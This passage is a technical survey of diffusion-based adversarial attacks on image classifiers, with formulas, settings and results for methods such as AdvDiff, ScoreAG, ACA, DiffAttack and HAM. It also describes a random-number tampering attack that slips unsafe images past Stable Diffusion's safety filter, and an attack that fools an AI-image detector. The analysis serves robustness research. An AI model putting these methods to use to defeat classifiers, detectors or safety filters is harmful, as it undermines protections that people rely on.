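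The weak point is $p(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$, which in Bayes' rule is the probability that the finished image will get the label $y_a$, given the current noisy state. AdvDiff replaces it with the classifier's output on the noisy state. Dhariwal and Nichol could do this because they had trained their classifier on noisy images. An ordinary target classifier is trained only on clean images, so its output on a noisy state may have little to do with the label it will give the finished image. The algebra is correct, but the attacker uses the wrong probability for much of the sampling run.

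AdvDiff also uses the naive guidance described earlier. The gradient doesn't pass through the clean estimate, so its off-manifold part reaches the state unfiltered. Lee and colleagues, who use AdvDiff as their main baseline, likewise describe it as injecting raw classifier gradients.

The update of the starting noise relies on a much rougher approximation. Its derivation assumes that $\log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ is linear between the finished image $x_0$ and $x_T$, which is almost pure noise. The update also adds a gradient computed for the finished image directly to the starting noise, although computing the correct direction would require differentiating through the entire sampler.

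In the line example, a deterministic sampler would keep the part of this push that points along the line. A random sampler keeps only about 0.6% of that part, because it replaces nearly all of the starting noise during sampling. Extra passes can still help because each one gives the attacker another attempt.

### Results without a defence

Dai and colleagues tested the images on a normally trained ResNet-50. They counted any wrong label as a success, even for the targeted version of the attack. In the table, precision is roughly the share of generated images that are close to a real image.

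| ImageNet | Success on ResNet-50 | FID | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without attack | not reported | 12.3 | 0.94 | not reported |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 16.2 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 22.8 | 0.85 | 9.6 |

The targeted attack almost always succeeds and raises FID by about a third. The entry for the unattacked generator's error rate is missing, so we can't calculate the attack's benefit, which is the difference between that rate and 99.8%. On MNIST, the attack succeeded less often, with rates of 94.2% against one small network and 92.1% against another, while ordinary PGD exceeded 99% on both.

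The untargeted version uses $-\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x_{t-1})$ to push the state away from the true label instead of toward a chosen one. Dai and colleagues say its FID is worse because moving away from a class doesn't follow the normal diffusion process. The gradient suggests a more specific reason. As the previous section explained, a push toward a target label fades as the classifier's probability for that label approaches 1. With two classes, the untargeted gradient instead has the factor $(1-p_y)$, which approaches 1 as the probability $p_y$ of the true label falls to zero. The untargeted push is therefore strongest after the attack has succeeded, and it keeps moving the image further past the decision boundary.

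This would also explain why untargeted images transfer better. Untargeted images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 in 52.0% of cases, compared with 20.5% for targeted images. For Inception-v3, the rates were 42.7% and 14.9%. FID relies on features from an Inception-V3 network, so part of the rise to 22.8 may come from the attack's effect on those features and not from visible damage. Dai and colleagues make this point about the Inception Score, which depends directly on that network's labels.

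Their ablations varied one setting at a time. Raising $s$ or $a$ increased the success rate, but a strength of 10 badly degraded the images, with $s$ producing noisy textures and $a$ producing noise across the image. More passes helped against an accurate classifier but distorted the starting noise and lowered image quality. Guidance during denoising was already effective by itself, so they recommend few passes.

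### When to push

Dai and colleagues also varied when guidance was active and found it ineffective early in denoising, because the classifier can't recognise anything in a very noisy image. But the formula gives those early steps most of the weight. In Ho and colleagues' schedule with $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the weights $\sigma_t^2$ add up to about 10 over 1,000 steps. Only about 3% of that falls in the last 157 steps, where the noise variance $h$ is below 0.23. At about that noise level, Vaeth and colleagues' face classifier, trained on clean images, had fallen to chance. The DDIM version distributes the weight in the same proportions when the steps are small. The change to the image also depends on the size of the gradient, but the classifier's gradient is useful in only a small part of the schedule.

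The obvious remedy is to start adding the gradient later. Dai and colleagues list an interval of 0 to 0.2 for ImageNet and 0 to 0.5 for MNIST, which probably means they guided only the last fifth of denoising on ImageNet, or 40 of the 200 steps, and the last half on MNIST.

If the attack starts later, the classifier can recognise the image, but the sampler has fewer steps left to correct any changes that the gradient has made off the manifold. Sampling also settles an image's structure before its detail, so a successful early change may alter what the image shows, while a late one mostly alters texture.

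Experiments give only partial guidance on when it is best to add the gradient. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025), a close relative of AdvDiff, varied the number of final steps under attack. Attacking more steps raised the success rate but worsened FID. This doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because including earlier steps also increases the total push. A fair test would keep the total push constant and apply it at different noise levels.

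In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) compared their attack, ScoreAG, with DiffAttack, which edits an image using only the last few denoising steps. A CIFAR-10 classifier still had 14.4% accuracy after DiffAttack, while ScoreAG reduced its accuracy to zero. They attribute DiffAttack's weaker result to its restriction to late steps, but the two attacks differ in many other ways.

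Training a separate classifier on noisy images would make early guidance more informative, as Dai and colleagues suggest. But this classifier would have to reproduce the target classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Otherwise, the attack would fool the separate classifier but might not change the target's label.

### AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, run a small PGD attack inside each denoising step. After an ordinary step toward class $y$ has produced a state $z_0$, they repeat

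$$z_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon_t}\!\left[z_i + \operatorname{sign}\nabla_{z_i} L\bigl(f(z_i), y\bigr)\right],$$

where $\Pi_{\epsilon_t}$ keeps the result within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon_t$ of $z_0$. The limit follows the sampler's noise schedule, so it shrinks as the image becomes clean. The attack is untargeted, and the inner loop stops as soon as the classifier gives a label other than $y$.

This stopping rule probably also delays the attack. An undefended classifier is likely to mislabel a very noisy state without any attack, in which case the PGD loop ends before it changes anything. The loop starts changing the image only once the classifier begins to label it correctly. After that, each denoising step may restore the correct label, and the next loop may remove it again.

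AdvDiffuser can start from pure noise or use a photograph $x$. With a photograph, it first computes a mask $m$ with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses a classifier's gradients to find the image regions that matter most for a label. After each attacked step, it combines the result $z_I$ with a copy of the photograph at the matching noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\mathrm{photo}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot z_I ,$$

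where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last copy contains no noise, so wherever $m = 1$ the finished picture is identical to the photograph. This protects the object a person would recognise and directs the attack to the background. It is a more reliable way to prevent flipped labels than trusting the sampler to hold the class, provided that the mask actually covers the object.

On faces generated from noise, AdvDiffuser made a gender classifier fail 99.1% of the time with an FID of 8.4, while a GAN attack made it fail 91.1% of the time with an FID of 15.6. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AdvDiffuser reduced a normally trained classifier's accuracy to zero while barely changing the images (LPIPS distance 0.03, structural similarity 0.99). Chen and colleagues describe the changes as following the shapes in the picture. Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with their own implementation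 of AdvDiffuser and found that AdvDiffuser altered textures noticeably, while AdvDiff's changes were fainter and concentrated on the outline of the mushroom in the picture.

ScoreAdv uses AdvDiff's push, including the update of the starting noise, and can also paste in the important regions of a reference photograph, as AdvDiffuser does. Its mask for these regions comes from ScoreCAM, which doesn't use gradients. ScoreCAM takes the classifier's internal activation maps, covers parts of the image according to each one, and weights each map by the score the true class then receives. In Huang and Tang's tests against ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of images at an FID of 44.9 with ScoreCAM, compared with 92.6% at an FID of 56.8 with Grad-CAM.

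Huang and Tang also attack face recognition, where the aim is to match a particular target face $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ instead of a label. Here they compute the gradient at the clean estimate and add it to the noisy state:

$$\tilde x_{t-1} = \bar x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s_a\, \nabla_{\hat x_0} \log p_f(x_{\mathrm{tar}} \mid \hat x_0),$$

where $\bar x_{t-1}$ is the state after the ordinary step and $s_a$ is the strength. Their reason is that the recognition model learned from clean images, so the clean estimate better reflects how it will behave. The same reason applies to an image classifier, yet for classifiers they keep AdvDiff's gradient at the noisy state. As in MPGD, the gradient doesn't pass through the diffusion network, so this version is cheap but lacks the factor that filters out off-manifold directions.

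The face attack transferred especially well between networks. Images made against one recognition network fooled two others in 83.9% and 97.5% of cases on a standard set of face photographs, while the best competing attacks reached 26.3% and 24.0%. On a second set, the rates were 55.0% and 84.0%. The attack may have found a weakness common to these networks, or the guidance may simply have drawn a face that resembles the target person, which would be the face-recognition equivalent of a flipped label. Huang and Tang report image-quality scores only for the ImageNet attack, so readers can't tell from their numbers which explanation is right.

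### ScoreAG and Diff-PGD

ScoreAG corrects the weak point in AdvDiff's derivation more directly. Kollovieh and colleagues begin with the probability that Bayes' rule asks for, which is the average of the classifier's output over all clean images compatible with the noisy state:

$$p(y_a \mid x_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p_f(y_a \mid x_0) \,\big|\, x_t\,\bigr].$$

Computing this would require many complete samples at every step, so they approximate it by running the classifier once on the clean estimate. The sampler then uses, in place of the score,

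$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t \mid y) + s_y\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_f\bigl(y_a \mid \hat x_0(x_t)\bigr).$$

This is look-ahead guidance with a wrong label. It works with an unmodified classifier and gives it an image without noise, though early in sampling this image is a blurry average of the possible finished images. The classifier's output for that average can differ from the average of its outputs for the finished images. In the example where the only images are $-1$ and $+1$, a classifier might label every positive number "plus" with certainty. At the noisy step described earlier, the clean estimate is 0.09, so the approximation gives "plus" a probability of 100%. The correct value is about 55%, because the finished image is almost as likely to be $-1$. Near the end of sampling, where the estimate is 0.99, the two values nearly agree.

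In its synthesis mode, ScoreAG generates a new image from noise. As a baseline, Kollovieh and colleagues report that with $s_y = 0$, the classifier was almost as accurate on generated images as on real ones. At $s_y = 0.125$, its accuracy fell substantially while FID stayed low. The images remained coherent up to 0.5, but at 1.0, where the CIFAR-10 classifier did worse than random guessing, quality declined visibly. They suggest using a low $s_y$ and discarding failed attacks, which combines the attacker's gradient with the rejection sampling described earlier.

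The transformation mode also begins from noise but pulls the clean estimate toward a given photograph $x^*$ with the extra term

$$-\frac{s_x}{2}\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\bigl\|x^* - \hat x_0(x_t)\bigr\|^2 .$$

The attack reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Part of this success comes from raising $s_y$ and trying again whenever an attempt fails. With fixed strengths on CIFAR-10, a stronger pull toward the photograph weakened the attack only slightly. Raising $s_x$ from 16 to 64 at $s_y = 48$ reduced the median distance from the original from 1.12 to 0.43, while the classifier's accuracy rose only from 0.10% to 0.34%.

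On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS distance was about a third of that of a strong bounded attack with a limit of 8/255, while on TinyImageNet it was larger, so the advantage depends on the dataset. Adding LPIPS to the guidance greatly reduced the distance on all three datasets, but this optimises the same measure used to judge the results.

In one ImageNet example, the classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a tiger shark, but labelled it a hammerhead after ScoreAG removed a small fish beside the shark. Some pixels had changed by 188 levels out of 255, far beyond any common limit, but the picture still showed a tiger shark.

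Diff-PGD comes from Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*. It starts from a photograph and keeps the ordinary PGD loop, but puts a short diffusion round trip in front of the classifier:

$$x_0^{(k)} = \mathrm{SDEdit}\bigl(x^{(k)}, K\bigr), \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left[x^{(k)} + a \operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x^{(k)}} L\bigl(f(x_0^{(k)}), y\bigr)\right].$$

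SDEdit adds $K$ steps of noise to an image and then removes them. The gradient passes back through both stages, so changes that denoising would erase have little influence on it. Diff-PGD therefore looks for a change that still works after denoising, whereas cleaning up a finished adversarial image would erase much of the attack. Xue and colleagues found that a $K$ of 10% to 30% of the full noising process worked well. Memory limits $K$, so they may divide the full process into only 40 steps and use four of them.

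The attack produces a perturbed photograph $x^{(n)}$, which stays within the pixel limit $\epsilon$, and a denoised version of it, which should look more natural but may exceed the limit. Xue and colleagues extend the method to attacks on a chosen region and to printed patches. For patches, they average the loss over changes in position, lighting and scale, then print the patch and photograph it on a real object.

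### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in their starting points and in how much work they do per image:

| Method | Starts from | Image given to the classifier | Work per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | noise | noisy state | 200 denoising steps, up to 5 passes |
| AdvDiffuser | noise, with an optional photograph pasted in | noisy state | 400 steps, up to 25 gradients in each |
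| ScoreAdv | noise, with an optional photograph pasted in | noisy state, or clean estimate for faces | 1,000 steps, 3 passes |
| ScoreAG | noise, with an optional pull toward a photograph | clean estimate | 1,000 steps, repeated after failures |
| Diff-PGD | photograph | photograph after noising and denoising | for example 4 denoising steps per PGD iteration |

Their success rates and quality scores are harder to compare. Three research groups have measured AdvDiffuser on undefended ImageNet classifiers, with quite different results:

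| AdvDiffuser as measured by | Success | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100% | 0.03 | 20.9 |
| Dai and colleagues | 95.4% | 0.21 | 26.8 |
| Huang and Tang | 91.4% | 0.14 | 45.4 |

Chen and colleagues attacked a different classifier, and the groups may also have used different images and settings. FID tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer images. Whatever the cause, the differences between the groups' FID scores are much larger than the gap between ScoreAdv's 44.9 and the 45.4 that Huang and Tang measured for AdvDiffuser.

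AdvDiff's results also vary between papers. Its success rate against ResNet-50 is 99.8% in Dai and colleagues' tests and 92.1% in Huang and Tang's. Its transfer rate to Inception-v3 is higher in the later paper, at 47.2%, compared with 14.9% for the original targeted version. Each of these papers ranks its own method first on most measures. There is good evidence that per-step guidance can fool an undefended classifier almost every time, but not enough to rank the methods precisely.

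### Later developments

*DiffAdvMAP* (2025) argues that each existing diffusion attack suits only particular conditions, and proposes a more flexible framework. Work from 2026 has moved toward attackers with less access and toward other kinds of data.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a per-step attack that needs no gradient from the target classifier. "Score-based" here refers to the confidence scores that the classifier returns, not to the diffusion model's score. The attack edits an existing image, and at every step one query to the classifier selects a competing class $y_{\mathrm{tar}}$. The diffusion model then supplies a direction toward that class from its own conditional predictions:

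$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid y_{\mathrm{tar}})}{p_\theta(x_t)} .$$

After this guided DDIM step, the attacker adjusts the latent using a limited number of further queries. Without the added direction, denoising under the original class mainly reconstructs the image and does not encourage a mistake.

The attack adds the same direction that classifier-free guidance uses to draw a class. This direction fits what the diffusion model has learned, so denoising is unlikely to remove it, whereas it might remove the raw gradient that AdvDiff adds. But because the direction draws a class, adding too much of it would make the image actually show the competing class. The attack counters this by keeping the original condition active, so its success depends on balancing two classes that the generator can draw well.

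Memory also limits attacks that account for later sampling steps. *IDATA* (2026), which presents an attack meant to transfer to unseen classifiers, reports that differentiating back through the denoising process uses memory roughly in proportion to the number of attacked steps. AdvDiff avoids this growth by computing each gradient at a single state, but it doesn't account for how the remaining steps will alter the change it adds.

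*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) extends adversarial guidance to the depth images that laser scanners produce. A realistic result here is a plausible scan of a scene, so how natural it looks to an untrained viewer is a poor measure of realism.

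## Changing the starting noise, one intermediate state, or the whole path

AdvDiff and similar attacks perturb the sample after every denoising step. An attacker can instead change a single state and run the ordinary sampler from there, without altering any later step. The earliest state they can change is the starting noise.

### Starting noise that looks typical

For a given caption, a deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into exactly one image. An attacker can draw noise at random until the classifier gets the finished image wrong. This is rejection sampling, so the generator could have produced that image without any attack. If the attacker optimises the noise instead, this remains true only while the noise still looks like a random draw.

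Stable Diffusion starts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 16,384 independent normal numbers. Together they form a vector with a length of about 128 and a standard deviation in length of 0.7. If an attacker moves every number up or down by 0.1, the change has a length of 12.8. If the change is at right angles to the original noise, the total length grows to 128.6, which is within one standard deviation of the average. The change is also small compared with the distance between two unrelated draws, which is about 181.

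A noise vector of ordinary length can still be unlike ordinary noise. If the attacker adds the same pattern of ups and downs to every draw, each vector moves 12.8 standard deviations along that pattern, which would practically never happen by chance. The divergence from ordinary noise is $12.8^2/2$, or about 82 nats. If the pattern depends on the draw, the change may be harmless. For example, rotating all noise vectors about the origin moves nearly every one of them but leaves their distribution unchanged. The danger is structure that random noise lacks, such as neighbouring values that agree too often, because the network wasn't trained on such noise.

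*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) optimises the starting noise against a detector of AI-generated images. The attack generates an image with an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 35 steps, simulates the effects of saving and reloading it, and adjusts the noise according to the detector's output, repeating this process up to 100 times. The paper calls the attack "on-manifold", which is reasonable as long as the optimised noise remains typical. The attack cannot change the correct label, because the image is AI-generated whatever it shows.

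### Tampering with the source of randomness

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with an image generator that the victim runs. The attacker compromises the software that supplies random numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. By controlling the noise, the attacker can in effect choose the picture if they also know the caption.

When the victim used the caption the attacker had planned for, the picture matched the planned one exactly in all 100 trials on each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. The structural similarity score was 1.00, compared with about 0.18 between untampered runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This was expected because a deterministic program produces the same output from the same inputs. A random sampler gave no protection because the attacker also controlled the later noise draws.

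When the attacker didn't know the caption, the similarity was only 0.22 to 0.28, depending on the guidance strength, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 with untampered noise. The paper's statement that the attack "operates independently of the user's prompt" is too strong, because an attacker without the caption can influence the picture but can't choose it.

You et al. also tested Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and 98% to 100% of pictures with unsafe target content passed it. They explain that an attacker can select noise whose picture the filter doesn't flag. This is rejection sampling again, done before the victim runs the generator.

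As a defence, You and colleagues take the starting noise from a hardware device based on quantum measurements and pass it directly to the sampler. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the similarity to 0.183, about the same as without tampering, and took less than a millisecond per image. The protection comes from bypassing the compromised source, so any other unpredictable source would also work. They list the operating system's entropy pool and the generators built into processors as cheaper options with weaker guarantees. None of these sources would help against an attacker who can also change the code that reads them.

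They call the attack inherently undetectable because it leaves no trace in the model's weights. But a user who gets the same picture twice from the same caption could notice that something is wrong, and comparing the installed software with its official release could reveal the change.

### ACA: back to the noise and forward again

To alter a particular photograph, an attacker can start from its inverted latent. The finished image must both resemble the photograph and fool the classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes these goals as conflicting, because no limit on pixel changes enforces the resemblance.

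Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) traces a photograph all the way back to the starting noise. In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) caption the photograph with another network, then run DDIM inversion for 50 steps. Stable Diffusion's usual guidance strength would magnify the small errors of inversion during reconstruction. To prevent this, they adjust the embedding of the empty caption, which classifier-free guidance uses for its unconditional prediction, separately at every step until the guided sampler retraces the inverted path.

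The attack itself changes only the starting noise $x_T$. Writing $F$ for the whole sampler and $x_0$ for the original, it looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1}\; L\bigl(f(F(x_T+\delta)),\, y\bigr) \;-\; 0.1\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(F(x_T+\delta),\, x_0\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and MSE is the mean squared error. ACA takes ten steps of size 0.04, each along the sign of the gradient, with momentum carrying over earlier gradients.

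Computing that gradient exactly would mean differentiating through all 50 denoising steps, which needs too much memory. ACA uses an approximation called the skip gradient. It rearranges the forward formula into $x_0 = (x_T - \sqrt{h_T}\,\varepsilon)/\alpha_T$ and treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, so the derivative of the finished image with respect to the noise is the constant $1/\alpha_T$, or about 14.58. *SCA* (2024), a follow-up that aims to preserve more of the photograph's meaning, also reports that the full gradient overflows memory and says that earlier attacks used the skip gradient.

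The noise $\varepsilon$ isn't fixed, because the network's prediction of it changes with $x_T$. In the line example, the true derivative of the deterministic sampler is 1 along the line and close to 0 off it, not 14.58. This error doesn't affect the attack, because ACA normalises each gradient before adding it to the momentum and then keeps only the signs, so any constant factor cancels. The approximation amounts to copying the gradient from the finished latent to the starting noise, entry by entry.

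ACA's update doesn't ensure that its changes are along the manifold, although Fazlija and colleagues describe them that way. If the gradient on the line is $(3, 4)$, the noise moves by $(0.04, 0.04)$, and the second component points off the line. The sampler then erases that component and keeps the first. The finished image is on the manifold because 50 denoising steps follow the change, whatever its direction. Part of the update is therefore wasted, and with a real generator, the signs may be wrong for many entries. This may be one reason ACA fooled the ResNet-50 it attacked only 88.3% of the time, while several older attacks exceeded 96%.

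ACA's strength is that its images transfer well to other networks. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier method, which alters colours. Without the attack, the average error rate across all ten networks was 6.8% on the original photographs and 7.4% after inversion and reconstruction, so nearly all of the success comes from changing the noise.

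The average transfer rate hardly depended on the substitute network, ranging from 54.4% to 59.5% across four quite different ones. The ACA paper concludes that the manifold determines how well the attack transfers. Another possible explanation is that the images changed so much that any classifier would have difficulty with them. The paper shows examples in which the main subject changes and suggests that poor captions are responsible, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

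ACA's images scored higher than the original photographs on five measures of visual quality, including 5.54 against 5.15 on one trained on aesthetic ratings. These measures score each image on its own, so they can't show whether it still depicts the same object, and a strawberry turned into a convincing tomato would lose no points. The attack took about 125 seconds per image, half of it for the inversion.

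### DiffAttack: changing a state near the end

DiffAttack, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), inverts only five of the sampler's 20 steps. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the noise variance $h$ at that point is about 0.3, so the photograph's layout is still largely present. The attack then optimises this one latent for 30 iterations and runs the remaining five steps to produce the picture.

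The loss has three parts. One is the usual classification loss, which the attack raises. The other two use the diffusion network's attention layers.

Cross-attention layers connect the words of a caption to regions of the picture, so the attention map for the word "mushroom" has high values where the mushroom is. DiffAttack averages these maps over the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the result, which spreads the attention for the class name evenly across the picture. DiffAttack relies on the idea that a diffusion model trained on a large amount of data can also recognise objects, and that a change which disrupts its recognition should disrupt other networks too.

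Self-attention layers relate the regions of a picture to one another and capture much of its structure. DiffAttack keeps a copy of the unattacked latent and penalises the squared difference between its self-attention maps and those of the attacked latent.

The cross-attention idea contributed little in the paper's test, which used Inception-v3 as the substitute. Adding the class name as a caption reduced the average accuracy of other networks from 70.0% to 66.5%, and the cross-attention loss reduced it further to 65.4%.

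The choice of state mattered much more for image quality. FID was 97.9 with ten inverted steps and 66.7 with five. The self-attention constraint and a better initial reconstruction together lowered the five-step figure to 62.3. The original photographs score 57.8 on this benchmark because the comparison uses only 1,000 of them. Inverting more steps gives the attack more freedom to change the image, including its layout.

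Images made against ResNet-50 reduced the average accuracy of ten other networks to 39.2%, compared with 40.9% for the strongest pixel-limited attack. Their FID was also much lower, at 62.6 against 79.8. When the images were made against Inception-v3 instead, the other networks kept 65.4% accuracy, whereas one pixel-limited attack reduced it to 58.4%.

DiffAttack's developers observed that their changes follow shapes in the picture, while pixel attacks add fine-grained noise, and they attribute the difference to denoising. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) casts doubt on part of this explanation, because it also produces smooth, spatially coherent changes but optimises the latent of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder directly, without any diffusion steps. The decoder alone can evidently remove much of the fine-grained pattern, so an attack through a latent diffusion model should look smoother than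 a pixel attack even if the sampler corrects nothing.

### TRAIL: retraining the network for one photograph

ACA and DiffAttack leave the diffusion network as it is. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAIL* that this limits attacks, because a network trained on natural images generates too few of the features that mislead classifiers. They retrain the network's weights for each photograph, over 100 iterations, with one loss that rewards misclassification and another that penalises distance from the photograph.

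To save memory, each retraining iteration in TRAIL runs the sampler to a randomly chosen step without recording gradients, predicts the clean image from there, and computes the gradient through that prediction alone. After retraining, TRAIL adds eight of 80 steps of noise to the photograph and denoises it with look-ahead guidance from the same two losses.

The premise agrees with the earlier argument that a successful attack has to change the distribution. But retraining also alters the score, which would otherwise help repair the image. TRAIL trains the modified score to add the attack, so realism depends much more on the distance loss and on adding little noise. At eight of 80 steps, $h$ is only about 0.1. Xue and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the original that grows with the amount of noise, and in their tests more noise raised the success rate and lowered the structural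 similarity.

TRAIL's average transfer rate from ResNet-50 was 75.1%, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack and 63.3% for ACA. TRAIL was sometimes less effective when the attack had to transfer between types of network. Its images from ResNet-50 succeeded 48.4% of the time on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, compared with 59.3% for ACA's.

The TRAIL paper also asked LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input, whether each picture belonged to its correct category. LLaVA rejected the correct label for 6.9% of the original photographs, 15.6% of DiffAttack's images, 22.0% of ACA's and 25.1% of TRAIL's. The paper counts these rejections as successful attacks, but some could equally be correct because the picture no longer shows its original subject. LLaVA still accepted the label for about three quarters of TRAIL's images.

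### AdvDiffEdit: attacking with yes-or-no answers

All of these attacks need a classifier's gradient, from either the target or a substitute. Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, assume an attacker who learns only whether the target's label is wrong. Their method, AdvDiffEdit, works in passes:

1. Add noise to the photograph's latent at a chosen strength, starting at 0.3 of the full schedule. Try up to 50 random noise samples. For each, compute the clean estimate, decode it and query the classifier.
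2. Keep the first sample whose clean estimate gets a wrong label. Make small random changes to that noise, and accept a change only if the label stays wrong and the picture moves closer to the photograph.
3. Denoise fully and query the classifier again. If the label is still wrong, stop.
4. If denoising has restored the correct label, start another pass from the result with less noise. If no sample worked in the first place, try again with more noise and weaker guidance.

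Using the clean estimate makes the search practical, because it takes one run of the network instead of a complete denoising run. But the classifier may mislabel a blurry clean estimate and then label the finished picture correctly. Wang and Cullina argue that the finished picture gets the same wrong label if the clean estimate is far enough past the decision boundary, and that this distance can be smaller when there is less noise.

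The idea is plausible, but the paper's formal version has a flaw. It defines the margin as the distance to the nearest successful image, which can never be negative, and then concludes that an attack succeeds when the margin is at least zero, a condition every image meets. The argument would work with a margin that is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, but it would still rely on the unproven assumption that the clean estimate and the finished picture differ less at lower noise.

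The success rate depends heavily on how much noise the method may add. Without the refinement in step 2, it was:

| Maximum strength | Success on the target |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 75.4% |
| 0.6 | 97.3% |

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, a strength of 0.3 corresponds to $h \approx 0.41$ and a strength of 0.6 to $h \approx 0.84$. At a strength of 0.6, the sampler redraws much of the picture. An attacker without gradients has to accept larger changes, because random noise rarely produces an image that is close to the photograph and still causes an error. Gradients let an attacker search for such an image directly.

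With about 1,000 queries per image, AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 in 96.8% of cases and three other networks in 59.5% on average. Two older methods that need only yes-or-no answers, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, used 20,000 and 5,000 queries, and their images fooled the other networks in 8.2% and 7.1% of cases. Those images were closer to the originals (LPIPS distances of about 0.05, against 0.14 for AdvDiffEdit) but as a set looked much less like photographs (FID scores of 126 and 115, against 68.2).

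### HAM: correcting the path at every step

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, object to changing only one state. They liken it to an initial push followed by free fall, in which small errors add up because nothing corrects them. As evidence, they compare the network's predicted noise along two paths, one reconstructing the clean photograph and one starting from an attacked latent. The two predictions diverge as sampling proceeds, most at the last step.

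This growth doesn't occur in the line example. An offset pointing off the line shrinks at the same rate as the noise, so the error in the predicted noise stays constant. An offset along the line persists, but its effect on the predicted noise fades. Growth therefore depends on features the example leaves out, such as an inaccurate score, or separate groups of images where a small offset can change which group the final image belongs to.

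Any successful attack must make the paths diverge somewhat, because the finished image has to change. Near the end of sampling, the predicted noise is the small difference between the state and the clean estimate, divided by an even smaller $\sqrt{h}$, so slight differences in detail change it a lot. The comparison therefore shows that the paths separate, but not how much of the separation damages the picture.

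Wang and colleagues blame captions as well. An ambiguous caption gives the sampler conflicting directions, and classifier-free guidance exaggerates them. Their method, HAM, therefore avoids captions and intervenes at every step. It first inverts the photograph with an accurate solver and stores the clean path $z_t^*$. It then starts from step 12 of 30, where $h$ is roughly 0.55, and repeats the following until the picture is finished:

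1. Run a trial denoising from the current latent $z_t$ to a finished picture, classify it, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_t$. Add 0.9 times the accumulated gradient from earlier steps. The result is $g_t$.
2. Remove the part of $g_t$ that lies along the predicted noise $\epsilon_t$:
$$\Pi(g_t) = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot \epsilon_t}{\|\epsilon_t\|^2}\,\epsilon_t .$$
3. Push the latent along the signs of the result, with a strength proportional to the noise level:
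$$\hat z_t = z_t + 0.035\,\sqrt{\frac{h_t}{h_{12}}}\;\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\Pi(g_t)\bigr).$$
4. Give each channel of the latent the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it has on the clean path:
$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z_t^*) + \sigma(z_t^*)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)} .$$
5. Take an ordinary DDIM step with a modified network. In place of the cross-attention that would bring in a caption, the network applies its self-attention a second time, without any retraining.

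The trial runs are a more exact form of look-ahead guidance, since they denoise completely instead of relying on a blurry estimate of the clean image. Because the attack starts late, the trials take only $12 + 11 + \dots + 1 = 78$ denoising steps in total, compared with 150 for DiffAttack's 30 iterations of five steps. Wang and colleagues measured 21.6 seconds per image for HAM, 29.9 for DiffAttack and more than 200 for ACA.

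The alignment in step 4 is a weak constraint. A Stable Diffusion latent has thousands of values in four channels, and matching each channel's mean and standard deviation fixes only eight statistics. Shuffling the positions of the values within each channel would leave all eight unchanged but make the decoded picture unrecognisable. The alignment can stop a gradual drift in overall brightness, colour or contrast, but it can't return an arbitrary latent to the manifold.

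The projection in step 2 relies on the assumption that the score is perpendicular to the manifold. HAM then partly undoes this projection in step 3 by taking the sign of each entry. Suppose the predicted noise is $(1, 2)$ and the projected gradient is $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to it. Taking signs gives $(1, -1)$, which again has a component along the predicted noise.

HAM's own theory also suggests that projection changes the gradient little. Under the assumptions of its theorem, a gradient passed back through the denoising steps is already almost tangential, because denoising suppresses the normal part. This agrees with the analysis of look-ahead guidance above. Projection could still help with the momentum term, which includes gradients from earlier steps, where the tangent directions were different.

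### What HAM gains

The table shows the average success rate on networks other than the substitute, as Wang and colleagues measured it.

| Substitute network | HAM | ACA | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 63.9% | 60.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.6% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| Swin-B | 63.4% | 63.2% | 59.7% |
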